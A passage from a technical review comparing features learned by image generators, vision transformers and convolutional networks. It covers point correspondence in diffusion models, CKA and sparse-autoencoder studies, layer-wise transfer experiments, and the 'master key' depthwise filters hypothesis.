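PSNR measures pixel error on a logarithmic scale, SSIM compares local structure, and LPIPS is a perceptual distance. The best PSNR corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 17% of the full brightness range, compared with 20% for the baseline, so the reconstructions remain rough. Dravid and colleagues suggest that the matched units help by constraining the layout early in the generator. The comparison doesn't include reconstructions guided by unmatched pairs, which would show how much of the gain depends on the matching.

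The same search can edit an image. To empty a glass of beer, the researchers lowered the target for one or two units and searched for a code that met it. They also removed food from a plate and added a tongue to a dog. These edits steer the image but don't test the unit's causal role, because a new code can change every unit in the generator. Changing the units directly, as in *GAN Dissection*, created visible flaws in large GANs that generate many kinds of image.

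### Point correspondences in diffusion models

Diffusion models blur the line between generating and recognising because they take an image as input. During training, a program mixes a photograph *x*₀ with Gaussian noise ε,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

and the network learns to predict the noise. A larger step *t* means more noise. When there is little noise, the network's input is almost a complete photograph, so features useful for recognition are less surprising here than in a GAN.

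Dravid and colleagues suspected that their 2023 matching method failed on these models because the noisy input determines the result of each step more than any single unit does. The matches they found in 2026 with one-step models fit this explanation but do not prove it.

There is more evidence about features spread over many units. Tang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Correspondence from Image Diffusion*, added noise to real photographs, ran them through a diffusion model and recorded the activations of one layer. They took a point on an animal or object in one photograph, such as a cat's ear, and looked for the position in a second photograph with the most similar activations. A match counted as correct if its distance from the correct point was within 10% of the length of the longer side of the object's bounding box. They tested on SPair-71k, which has 12,234 test pairs in 18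 categories, and compared each diffusion model with a recogniser trained on essentially the same images.

| Training images | Diffusion model | Recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, without labels | ADM: 46.3% | DINO: 33.9% |
| LAION, images with captions | Stable Diffusion: 52.9% | OpenCLIP: 38.4% |

Neither diffusion model was trained to match points. Tang and colleagues chose the layer and noise level using SPair-71k, which probably raises the scores somewhat, but they did the same for the recognisers. The result shows that a generator's activations carry information about object parts, but not that the recognisers represent those parts in the same way, because the test compared activations only within each model.

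Combining models gives some indication of how much their features overlap. *A Tale of Two Features* (2023) found that Stable Diffusion gave detailed spatial information but sometimes matched the wrong part, while DINOv2 gave fewer but more accurate matches. Combining their features significantly improved the matching, so each model had information that the other lacked or represented less clearly.

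Adding DINOv2's features helped a newer generator, FLUX, much less. In *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (2025), FLUX's features scored 67.1% on SPair-71k alone and 67.6% with DINOv2's added. Another generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, benefited more. The paper suggests that FLUX's features are closer to DINOv2's because of FLUX's size and longer training, or because the two models share training images.

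### Alignment with recognisers

*Representation Alignment for Generation* (2024) measured the similarity between image generators and recognisers by scoring whether the same images are close neighbours in both models. Even after 7 million training steps, diffusion transformers were weakly aligned with DINOv2, and less so than MoCov3, another self-supervised recogniser, was with DINOv2. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), the alignment rises with model size and training.

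Training a diffusion transformer to imitate DINOv2's features makes it learn faster, which suggests that recognition features are useful for generation. The resulting similarity is not evidence of convergence, because training imposes it. *From Plato to Aristotle* compares 27 recognisers and finds that the benefit depends much more on how similarities between patches are arranged across the image than on how well the features predict labels.

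Separately trained diffusion models can produce nearly the same image from the same noise, but they do not necessarily have the same units. *From Plato to Aristotle* leaves open which similarities between their internal representations are as reliable as the similarity between their images.

### Sparse autoencoder studies

Sparse autoencoders can find features in diffusion models that no single unit isolates, and researchers can change those features to test their effect. *SharedSAE* (2026) trained one autoencoder across several blocks of a diffusion model and all its denoising steps. Changing the autoencoder's features erased objects, nudity and artistic styles from the images, although traces of the erased concept could remain or another concept could replace it. The features that best represented a concept changed from block to block, and styles were spread over many features. The result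 of a comparison with a recogniser could therefore depend on the block and the denoising step.

*CASL* (2026) used human-defined concepts to select directions in a diffusion model's activations, then altered these directions to see how the image changed. This tests the directions' causal role, but people chose the concepts, so finding them in the model is weaker evidence that it organises images the way a recogniser does.

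An image generator can also be steered from outside its image network. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to Stable Diffusion's text encoder, which processes the prompt. Changing the autoencoder's features altered the generated image, but these features represent words and are not visual units.

### Differences in shape and background reliance

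A text-to-image diffusion model can also classify images. A program adds noise to a photograph, has the model remove it once for each candidate label, and picks the label that gives the smallest error. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) found that such classifiers rely on shape over texture about as much as people do, which no discriminative model had done by then. If a picture has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, they tend to label it "cat".

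The paper attributes this to denoising, which favours low spatial frequencies and therefore the overall shape of an object. As evidence, it reports that Imagen, the most shape-reliant model, matched human accuracy on blurred images, and that diffusion-style training greatly increased reliance on shape.

Reliance on shape does not make these classifiers robust in general. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) compared Stable Diffusion 2 with an OpenCLIP model that has the same text encoder. The diffusion classifier was less biased when it had to link attributes to the right objects, but relied more on the background and on the order of objects by size. Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture, showed the same general pattern. These tests measure the decisions of whole models, which could differ even if the models share many detectors, because each may weight them differently.

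## Do vision transformers learn the same features as convolutional networks?

Vision transformers develop many of the same kinds of features as convolutional networks, from colour contrasts and lines to curves, textures, parts and whole objects. These features appear in roughly the same order. Vision transformers also have features tied to fixed positions in the image, and their activations tend to change more gradually from layer to layer. Most of the evidence for shared features comes from people recognising familiar kinds of features, since few studies have applied the same method to both types of network.

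### Attention to near and distant patches

Receptive fields in a convolutional network grow gradually with depth, whereas attention can combine patches from opposite corners of the image in the first block. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) notes that self-attention can also implement local receptive fields, as a convolution does, although nothing in its design requires it to.

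Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, measured how trained transformers use this freedom. Each self-attention block has several heads, and each head computes its own mixture of the patches. Suppose a head gives patch *k* the weight *A* when it updates patch *q*, and the two patches are *d* pixels apart. Over *N* patches, the head's mean attention distance is

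$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q}\sum_{k} A_{qk}\,d_{qk}$$

A head that always takes half its information from the patch itself and half from a patch 32 pixels away has a mean distance of 16 pixels. The researchers averaged this distance over 5,000 images. In transformers trained on JFT-300M, a Google dataset of about 300 million images, the lowest layers had both local and global heads, and the highest layers had only global ones.

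Large transformers trained only on ImageNet did not learn to attend locally in their lower layers, and they were much less accurate. Local processing therefore seems useful in early layers, and transformers have to learn it from data, while convolutional networks have it built in. Global heads also compute something different from local ones. Raghu and colleagues compared groups of heads from the first block with early layers of a ResNet and found that the similarity fell steadily as attention distance grew.

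### Similarity between whole layers

These comparisons used centred kernel alignment (CKA), an alignment score for the pattern of similarities between images. After subtracting each unit's average activation, let *K* contain the dot products between one layer's activations for every pair of images, and let *L* contain the same for the other layer. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2\;\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

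Rotations don't affect CKA, so the toy network with two stripe units would score 1 against its rotated copy. Doubling one unit's activations would lower the score against the original to 0.86.

Early and late layers differed clearly in ResNets but were much more alike in transformers. The lower half of a ResNet resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a transformer, and the upper half resembled roughly the next third. The transformer's remaining layers were less similar to any part of the ResNet. Raghu and colleagues suggest that these layers mainly update the class token, an extra vector, not tied to any image patch, that the model uses to predict the label.

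Much of the similarity between a transformer's layers comes from skip connections, which add a block's input to its output so that information can pass through unchanged. ResNets also have skip connections, but these have more influence in transformers. In transformers trained without the skip connections in one block, the layers before that block had little in common with the layers after it. Removing them from a middle block also reduced performance by 4%. A high similarity score between an early and a late transformer layer may therefore mean only that the network has carried the early features forward.

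Transformers also preserved location better than ResNets. In the last block, the vector for a patch in the interior of the image was most similar to the input patch at the same place, whereas ResNet activations were about equally similar to patches over a broad area. Part of this difference comes from how the networks classify images. ResNets average over all positions before they classify, and a transformer trained with averaging instead of a class token also lost much of its localisation.

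### Synthesised images for transformer units

CKA compares whole layers, so it can't identify the features in them. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, synthesised images for individual units in 38 transformers of several designs. The images for hidden neurons in the MLP blocks progressed from edges and textures in early layers to object parts and then whole objects, as in convolutional networks. The method failed on the vectors that attention uses to compare and mix patches, mostly producing high-frequency patterns. Ghiasi and colleagues suspect that these vectors, with only 768 numbers each, mix too many features together, while the 3,072 MLP neurons can keep them more separate.

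Many activation maps were surprisingly local. For example, one unit in the fifth layer was active on the gravel in a photograph but not on the lizard standing on it. Attention would have allowed the unit to respond anywhere in the image, so the transformer must have learned to preserve spatial information.

The two studies disagree about the last layer. Ghiasi and colleagues found its activation maps fairly uniform and tested whether each patch's vector now described the whole image. They applied the classifier, trained only on the class token, to one patch at a time. It was right 75.8% of the time on average, compared with 84.2% for the class token. They concluded that the last layer mixes the patches much as average pooling does.

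Raghu and colleagues had found that single patches in a transformer with a class token were poor predictors of the image's class. However, they used different trained models and fitted new classifiers with only ten images per class. A patch's vector can carry both a label and a location, so a patch that predicts the class well has not necessarily lost its position. Both studies found that information about location persists through most of the network.

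Ghiasi and colleagues also compared what image information the networks rely on. With the labelled object masked out, ViT-B/16 had a normalised top-5 accuracy of 31.6%, compared with 18.7% for ResNet-50. With the background masked out, the figures were 95.6% and 89.7%. Transformers also lost less accuracy than convolutional networks when the researchers removed fine detail from the images. The models were trained differently, so architecture may not be the only cause of these differences. The tests also measured only the networks' classifications, which don't directly show whether their internal features are the same.

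The training task also affects which features a transformer learns. Ghiasi and colleagues found that some units in CLIP-trained transformers responded to themes such as music or death across visually dissimilar objects, but they found no such units in transformers trained only as classifiers.

### An annotated set of 6,600 features

A transformer unit often mixes unrelated features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* therefore used sparse autoencoders to examine three transformers: a supervised ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP. The researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each layer's residual stream, the running total that skip connections carry through the network. These autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the largest activations instead of penalising activity.

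The researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated how easy the resulting features and neurons were to interpret, without knowing which was which. Both groups found the features clearly more interpretable in every layer. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret, with features such as the narrow space between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene.

The researchers then annotated 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in total, and checked one another's descriptions. In all three models, colours and lines were common in early layers, and objects and other semantic categories became more prominent in deeper layers. One feature in the supervised ViT responded to the foreheads of various animals. The overall pattern was similar across the three training methods, so it does not depend on class labels.

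Curve features can be compared more closely with those in InceptionV1. The researchers drew curves at many angles and found that each curve feature in the ViT's second layer responded consistently to a particular angle, and together the features covered all angles. However, each drawn curve fitted within one 16-pixel-wide patch, while InceptionV1's full curve detectors respond to arcs with a radius of about 60 pixels. The tiny curve detectors in InceptionV1's third layer may be the closer counterpart.

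The researchers also traced which earlier features contribute to a curve feature. They estimated the importance of a connection from feature *u* to a later feature *d* as

$$I(u\to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u')$$

Here *m* is the activation to be explained and *u′* is the median activation of *u*. If *u* is 3 above its median, an increase of 1 in *u* adds 0.5 to *d*, and an increase of 1 in *d* adds 2 to *m*, the importance is 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3.

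For a feature that detects the upper half of a curve, colour contrasts fed into a line detector, which fed into a simple curve detector, and lines and simple curves then fed into the final feature. This sequence closely resembles the one in InceptionV1. Lines at different angles also combined into curves in DINOv2 and CLIP. But the method averages each feature over all patches, so it can't show whether the contributing lines have to lie along an arc, which the weights in InceptionV1 can show. Vision transformers and convolutional networks therefore build curve detectors from similar simpler features, but this evidence doesn't establish that they combine them in the same spatial arrangement.

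### Features tied to position and the patch grid

Some transformer features respond to a place in the image, whatever it contains. The study identified these position detectors by how much a feature's activity reveals about location:

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p\log\frac{f_p}{f}+(1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right]$$

*T* is the number of patches, *f*ₚ is how often the feature is active at patch *p*, and *f* is how often it is active overall. A feature that is active equally often at every patch scores 0. On a 14-by-14 grid, a feature that is always active in one column and never elsewhere scores 0.26. The cut-off was 0.05.

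Early position detectors marked particular rows, columns or patches, and deeper ones marked broader, less precise areas. Together they covered the whole image. Later features used these detectors. For example, a detector for the left side of an object drew on broad position detectors, which in turn drew on more precise ones.

These features probably come from the position embeddings. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that nearby patches, and patches in the same row or column, have similar position embeddings. A standard convolutional network has no position embeddings, so it has much less opportunity to learn position detectors.

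The patch grid also limits early features. One detector of L-shaped corners responded only if the corner fell within a single patch. Convolutional filters with overlapping windows largely avoid this problem.

### Limits of the autoencoder evidence

The researchers did not train autoencoders on a convolutional network, so they relied on published descriptions of InceptionV1 for the comparison. *SALVE* (2025) applied the same autoencoder method to a convolutional network, ResNet-18, and a transformer, ViT-B/16, and found analogous class-specific features in both. The transformer's features included one for churches and one for English springer spaniels. Using the same method makes the comparison fairer, but two classifiers with the same labels would likely separate the same classes anyway.

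Feature labels can also be wrong. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that the images and patches that activate a feature most strongly may be misleading if the feature is not confined to one part of the image. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoencoder features can change between runs, split into related features or mix several together, and treats them as candidates rather than established concepts. It also finds that the layer where a feature is easiest to detect can change during training, mostly early on and more often towards earlier layers. Finding a feature at different depths in two networks is therefore weak evidence that they process it differently.

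### Do the networks pass through the same steps?

Two networks could reach similar final representations by different routes. For example, one might separate images first by shape and then by colour, while the other does the reverse. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026) looks for such differences in four models. The vision transformer ViT and the modern convolutional network ConvNeXt were trained as classifiers. DINOv2 is self-supervised, and iGPT is a transformer that predicts the next pixel.

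They used information imbalance, which tests whether an image's nearest neighbour in one layer is also close to it in another:

$$\Delta(A\to B) = \frac{2}{N}\,\big\langle r^B \mid r^A=1\big\rangle$$

For each of *N* images, the program finds the nearest neighbour in layer *A* and looks up that neighbour's rank by distance in layer *B*. The angle brackets denote the average of these ranks. With 10,000 images, an average rank of 500 gives a score of 0.1, while unrelated layers score about 1. Unlike CKA, the score can differ between the two directions, which can show that one layer contains information the other lacks.

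Layers at similar relative depths were generally the most alike, even across architectures. The exception was iGPT. All its layers were similar to one another and most resembled the early layers of other models. Raghu and colleagues found a somewhat different alignment, in which half of a ResNet corresponded to a quarter of a transformer, but the two studies used different models and measures, and both found the stages in the same order.

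Mahaut and Baroni grouped images by edge density, colour warmth and texture to see what changes with depth. In early layers, over 48% of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared at least one of these low-level categories with it, compared with 15.2% expected by chance. The share fell considerably in the late layers of ViT and ConvNeXt but stayed high in DINOv2 and iGPT. In all the models except iGPT, neighbours in deeper layers increasingly showed objects that people call by the same names. The loss of low-level information is therefore tied more closely to the training task than to the architecture, since it occurred in both classifiers, ViT and ConvNeXt, but not in the other two transformers.

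Architecture seems to matter more for how smoothly the activations change from layer to layer. In ViT and DINOv2, layers became steadily less alike the farther apart they were. ConvNeXt was irregular. Compared with its middle layer, three consecutive layers had imbalances of about 0.2, about 0.3 and less than 0.2. Simple classifiers trained on each ConvNeXt layer to detect a single ImageNet class also sometimes succeeded at one layer, failed at the next and then succeeded again. Each test used only about five held-out images of the class, which exaggerates the jumps, but results for the other models mostly varied less on the same test.

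Mahaut and Baroni suggest that the irregularity arises because convolution combines only nearby values. That can't be the only cause, because a ConvNeXt trained with DINOv3's self-supervised method changed more smoothly than the one trained as a classifier, though still less smoothly than the transformers.

### A comparison through brain recordings

In *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?*, Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) compared six convolutional networks and two transformers by how well they predict electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity at the scalp. The recordings came from ten people viewing images. For each layer, the researchers compressed the activations to 3,000 numbers, fitted a linear model to predict the EEG on 16,540 images, and tested it on 200 others. The comparison is indirect, because two networks can predict the same signal from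 different features.

Early and intermediate layers of convolutional networks and transformers predicted the EEG about equally well, provided the researchers kept every patch's vector from the transformers. The later layers of the convolutional networks predicted it less well, but late transformer blocks still predicted it well, especially more than 200 milliseconds after the image appeared.

To separate the effects of training objective and architecture, the study included pairs of models that differ mainly in one or the other. ResNet-50 and MoCo-v1 differ in objective, and CLIP-RN50 and CLIP-ViT differ in architecture.

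| Model | Design | Training task | Peak correlation, best layer | Peak correlation, all layers combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | Predicting class labels | 0.653 | 0.670 |
| MoCo-v1 | Convolutional | Self-supervised | 0.646 | 0.673 |
| CLIP-RN50 | Convolutional | Matching images with text | 0.638 | 0.659 |
| CLIP-ViT, all patches | Transformer | Matching images with text | 0.629 | 0.640 |
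| CLIP-ViT, class token only | Transformer | Matching images with text | 0.448 | 0.476 |
| DINOv2, all patches | Transformer | Self-supervised | 0.660 | 0.656 |

Baghel and colleagues conclude that architecture causes the divergence. The combined scores can't establish this, because high scores in early layers can mask a decline in later ones. The layer-by-layer curves are better evidence. They show MoCo-v1 and CLIP-RN50 weakening with depth much as the supervised networks did. This also counts against the study's suggestion that training on class labels causes the decline, since neither network was trained on them.

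Part of the gap may come from what the researchers measured. The last layers of most of these convolutional networks give a single vector for the whole image, while the best transformer scores use a separate vector for every patch. Using only a transformer's class token lowered its peak score by much more than any difference between the families. But the class token in late blocks still predicted the later EEG response relatively well, so using a single vector probably doesn't explain the entire gap.

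Baghel and colleagues contrast their result with a 2024 functional magnetic resonance imaging study by Conwell and colleagues. In that study, convolutional networks and transformers with matched training predicted activity in the visual cortex about equally well, and the training objective and images mattered more than architecture. It scored only the best layer for each brain region, so it could have missed a difference confined to the last layers.

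The choice between convolution and attention seems to have little effect on whether a network develops line, curve, texture and object features. It has more effect on how early in the network distant parts of the image interact, how much of its input each layer passes on unchanged, and whether features can depend on absolute position.

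## Do features become more specific to the task with depth?

The first layer of a network trained on photographs usually contains edge and colour filters that would suit almost any visual task, while each unit in a classifier's last layer represents a single label. Features must therefore become specific to the task somewhere in between. The best-known evidence that they do so gradually comes from a 2014 experiment with a network much like AlexNet. Later work has complicated that picture, mainly by separating a filter's spatial pattern from the way a layer combines its input channels. The spatial patterns differ little between tasks at any depth, so most of the specificity probably lies in how the channels are combined.

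### The 2014 transfer experiment

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) defined the generality of a layer's features as their usefulness for a second task. They randomly split the 1,000 ImageNet classes into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each half. They then copied the first *n* layers of one network into a new network, gave the remaining layers random weights, and trained the new network on B.

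The copied layers came from the network trained on A (transfer) or the one trained on B (self-transfer). The researchers either froze these layers or let them keep learning (fine-tuning). A network trained on B in the ordinary way reached 62.5% accuracy, and the frozen versions compared with it as follows.

| Layers copied and frozen | Self-transfer (B to B) | Transfer (A to B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | No loss | Almost no loss |
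| 3 | Some loss | Slight loss |
| 4 or 5 | Largest loss | Larger loss, mostly also present in self-transfer |
| 6 or 7 | Almost no loss | Clear loss, mostly absent from self-transfer |

The losses in the self-transfer column are surprising because those networks kept their own features and relearned the same task. Yosinski and colleagues attribute the losses to co-adaptation, in which units in neighbouring layers adjust to one another as they train together. Retraining could not restore that fit when one side was frozen. Near the output there is little left to relearn, so the losses mostly disappear.

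Self-transfer therefore serves as a control. If *b* is the accuracy of the ordinary network, *s* that of self-transfer and *t* that of transfer, the total loss splits into two parts:

$$b - t_n = (b - s_n) + (s_n - t_n)$$

The first part measures broken cooperation and the second measures features specific to A. Suppose the three accuracies were 62%, 57% and 55%. Of the seven points lost, five would come from broken cooperation and two from specificity. Without the control, we would attribute all seven to specificity.

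Fine-tuning removed the loss of accuracy in self-transfer. In transfer, the fine-tuned networks were on average 1.6 percentage points more accurate than those trained only on B. Longer training can't explain this gain, because the fine-tuned self-transfer networks trained for just as long and didn't show it.

A random split makes the two tasks similar. ImageNet has 13 classes of cats, from tabbies to cheetahs, so each half gets six or seven, and a cat feature learned on A is useful for B. For a harder test, Yosinski and colleagues put 551 classes of man-made things in one half and 449 classes of natural things in the other. With seven layers copied and frozen, accuracy fell by 25 percentage points, compared with 8 for the random split. Features from the distant task were still better than random ones. With three or more layers of frozen random weights, accuracy was close to chance.

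These results made it standard to describe features in convolutional networks as moving from general to specific with depth. However, they come from a single architecture, with few runs per layer because each network took nine and a half days to train.

### What later transfer studies changed

Transfer can help for reasons other than shared features. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned ImageNet networks on other photographs, clip art, quick drawings and chest X-rays. Pretraining helped most on photographs, but it also helped somewhat on drawings and X-rays. They then cut the new images into blocks and shuffled them, in the extreme case into single pixels, which destroys any visual feature. As the blocks got smaller, the advantage of pretraining shrank for photographs and clip art, but not for drawings. Even on shuffled images,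 pretrained networks learned faster. Some of the benefit therefore comes from what they call low-level statistics, such as the distribution of pixel values.

Neyshabur and colleagues also found that the weights of fine-tuned networks stay close to their starting values. After training on the new photographs, a fine-tuned network's weights were at a distance of 165 from the original ImageNet weights, compared with 797 for a network trained from scratch. This may be why the benefit of the first dataset survived fine-tuning in the 2014 experiment. When Neyshabur and colleagues disturbed the weights of different layers, changes to later layers affected performance more, which agrees with the older account.

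The strongest challenge came from repeating the split between man-made and natural classes on newer networks. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) copied all 49 convolutional layers of a ResNet-50 trained on man-made classes, froze them, and trained only the classifier on natural ones. The network kept 92.5% of its original accuracy. If the original accuracy were 80%, that would be a loss of six percentage points, far less than the 25 points in 2014. Smaller ResNets lost much more, and the smallest lost about as much as the 2014 network.

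Babaiee and colleagues argue that if specialisation were inherent in deep layers, deeper and more accurate networks should show more of it, not less. But width could also explain the result. ResNet-50's classifier receives 2,048 features and ResNet-18's only 512, so the larger network may have more features that happen to suit the new task. The ResNet results also have no self-transfer control, so we can't tell how much of the remaining loss is due to specificity.

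In another test, they froze the late layers of a ResNet-18 and retrained the early ones. By the 2014 reasoning, the results would imply that late layers are general and early layers are specific. Presumably the early layers could learn to produce features that the frozen late layers could use. How general a layer appears therefore depends partly on which other layers can adapt.

### Spatial patterns and channel mixing

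A filter in a deep layer does two things at once: it looks for a spatial pattern in each input map, and it decides how much each map counts. Consider a small layer with two input channels, two output channels and filters that are one pixel high and three wide. Its weight tensor has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 numbers, arranged in four sheets:

| | Weights on input 1 | Weights on input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | (−1, 0, 1) | (2, 4, 2) |
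| Output 2 | (3, 0, −3) | (1, 2, 1) |

Every sheet in the first column is a multiple of (−1, 0, 1), an edge pattern, and every sheet in the second is a multiple of (1, 2, 1), a blur. The layer is therefore equivalent to two simpler steps. The first applies one spatial pattern to each input channel, and the second mixes the results with the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ -3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

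An ordinary convolution does not have to split up like this, since all four sheets could be unrelated. A depthwise-separable convolution builds the split into the architecture. Its depthwise step gives each input channel a single spatial filter *K*, and its pointwise step, a convolution with filters one pixel wide, combines the channels:

$$Y_i = \sum_j M_{ij}\,(K_j * X_j)$$

Here *X* is an input map, *Y* is an output map, and the asterisk means convolution. The small layer now has 10 weights (6 spatial and 4 mixing) instead of 12. The reduction is much larger in a real network. With 512 input channels, 512 output channels and 7×7 filters, an ordinary layer has 12.8 million weights and a separable one has 287,000, of which only 9% are spatial.

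This split matters for specificity because what a spatial filter detects depends on its input map. The edge pattern (−1, 0, 1) finds the border of a dark region if the map shows brightness, but the edge of an animal if the map shows where the fur is. Two deep layers could therefore contain identical spatial filters and still detect different things.

### Similar spatial patterns at every depth

In *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) collected 1.4 billion 3 × 3 filter sheets from 647 trained convolutional networks. The networks covered 11 tasks and 71 datasets, including medical scans and astronomy. They described each sheet as a weighted sum of nine principal components and compared the distributions of these weights across groups of networks. The distributions differed little between tasks or kinds of image. The clearest exception was GAN discriminators, the networks that judge whether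 an image is real. Their filters looked almost random.

The last tenth of the layers had the most distinctive patterns, and classifiers differed from one another most in their first and last layers. The collection is uneven, because 355 of the networks are ImageNet classifiers and many contain layers whose filters are nearly zero or nearly identical.

Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, looked for the main spatial patterns in each layer of VGG networks. They treated every sheet as a vector **w** and averaged over all pairs of output and input channels:

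$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{C_{\text{out}}C_{\text{in}}}\sum_{i,j}\mathbf{w}_{ij}\mathbf{w}_{ij}^{T}$$

The eigenvectors of Σ are the layer's main patterns, and the eigenvalues are their strengths. For the small tensor above, the eigenvectors are the blur (1, 2, 1), with strength 7.5, and the edge (−1, 0, 1), with strength 5. A different mixing matrix would change the strengths but not the patterns.

From the second layer on, the leading patterns were nearly the same in every layer, though they widened slightly with depth. They also looked the same for filters 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide and for networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Even a network trained on ImageNet with random labels, which it could only memorise, produced slightly distorted versions of the same patterns. These patterns therefore can't depend much on the task.

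Sharing leading patterns is a fairly weak kind of similarity, because many different collections of smooth filters could have similar ones. As with patches of photographs, the principal components can be much the same waves even when the exact covariances differ. Guth and Ménard also compared the patterns by eye, and the strengths of the patterns differed between layers.

Depthwise filters allow a more direct comparison, because each one can be viewed as a single picture. In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder to compress each filter to one number, and found that the filters fell into about ten groups. Most resemble a difference of Gaussians (a centre-surround shape) or its slope in one direction, and others are crosses. Ordinary convolutional filters from deep layers showed no visible pattern of this kind.

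| Network, filters 7 pixels wide | Filters assigned to a group |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 97% |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 95% |
| HorNet Tiny | 81% |
| MogaNet Small | 79% |
| ConvMixer | 57% |

A filter counted as a member of a group if its cosine similarity to a reconstructed pattern was at least 0.7. At that threshold, the pattern accounts for about half of the filter's variation (0.7² = 0.49), so the percentages include loose matches. All the networks were trained on versions of ImageNet, so this tests whether the groups recur across architectures, not across datasets.

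The mix of filter groups changed with depth. In ConvNeXt V2, centre-surround filters dominated the early layers, and almost all of the most common patterns in the last layer were crosses. EfficientNet-B4 had far fewer crosses, and one of its layers contained many square patterns found in none of the others. One layer of HorNet Tiny had almost no recognisable filters, and the researchers could not find out why.

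### The master key filters hypothesis

Babaiee and colleagues then proposed that sets of "master key" filters exist that suit visual data in general, and that depthwise filters tend towards them regardless of dataset, task or architecture. On the split between man-made and natural classes, a ConvNeXt Tiny reached 86.9% accuracy both with its own depthwise filters and with frozen filters copied in every layer from a network trained on the other half of the classes. Copying only the first three layers' filters and repeating them through the rest of the network also gave 86.9%, and shuffling the filters between layers gave 86.2%.

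Babaiee and colleagues also moved filters between datasets, using a small ConvNeXt. A network trained normally on Oxford Pets, which has fewer than 4,000 training photographs of cats and dogs, reached 36.3% accuracy. Retraining the other weights with its trained filters frozen raised this to 52.4%, and using frozen filters from a network trained on photographs of food raised it to 61.9%. Filters from Pets reduced accuracy on food from 87.3% to 78.2%. The researchers conclude that the size and variety of the training set matter more than its subject. Size can't be the whole explanation, because filters from ImageNet, by far the largest dataset and one with many breeds of dog, gave only 56.0% on Pets.

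In a follow-up, *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (2025), Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues reduced the set to eight filters. They sampled 50 candidates from an autoencoder, removed them one at a time while checking the accuracy of a ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, and refined the remaining filters in a second search. Four of the final eight resemble simple differences between neighbouring pixels. The other four are close to a Gaussian blur, a difference of Gaussians, and the horizontal and vertical slopes of a Gaussian. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) relates them to the idealised receptive fields of scale-space theory, a mathematical theory for describing images at different levels of detail.

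The researchers tested the eight filters in two ways. First, they replaced every filter *f* in a trained network with its closest match of the form *af′* + *b*, where *f′* is one of the eight, without retraining the network. Then they trained new networks in which the eight filters stayed frozen and only an added constant could change.

| Network | Original filters | Accuracy before replacement | After replacement | New network, ordinary training | New network, eight frozen filters |
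|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0% | 76.7% | 82.5% | 82.7% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Large | 27,072 | 85.8% | 81.2% | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| HorNet Tiny | 11,488 | 82.3% | 76.0% | 82.3% | 81.8% |

Replacing the filters with versions of eight random ones reduced accuracy to 1% or less. The trained filters must therefore be close to the chosen eight, including those in HorNet, which was not used in the search. The match is approximate, since replacing the filters with versions of the chosen eight lowers accuracy by four to six percentage points.

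### Random filters as a baseline

The transfer results would be stronger evidence if a network needed particular spatial filters. In ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, the depthwise filters account for about 325,000 of the 28 million parameters (1.2%), so when researchers freeze them, the rest of the network can still adapt to the new task.

Networks can do well with untrained spatial filters. In *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025) froze the spatial filters of ResNets and ConvMixers at their random starting values and trained only the channel mixing. These networks came close to the accuracy of fully trained ones, and the gap closed as the ResNets got wider. Training only the spatial filters and leaving the channel mixing random gave far worse results.

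Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) explain why this can work in *The Power of Linear Combinations*. An ordinary spatial convolution followed by a pointwise one is equivalent to a single convolution whose filters are weighted sums of the original filters. For example, neither (3, 1, 2) nor (4, 1, 1) looks like an edge filter, but subtracting the second from the first gives (−1, 0, 1). With enough random filters, training can build almost any pattern it needs. On ImageNet, freezing random spatial filters lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points in networks with pointwise layers after the spatial ones, and by 35 points in ResNet-18, which has no pointwise layers there. The 2014 network also lacked these layers, which may help explain why its random weights performed so badly.

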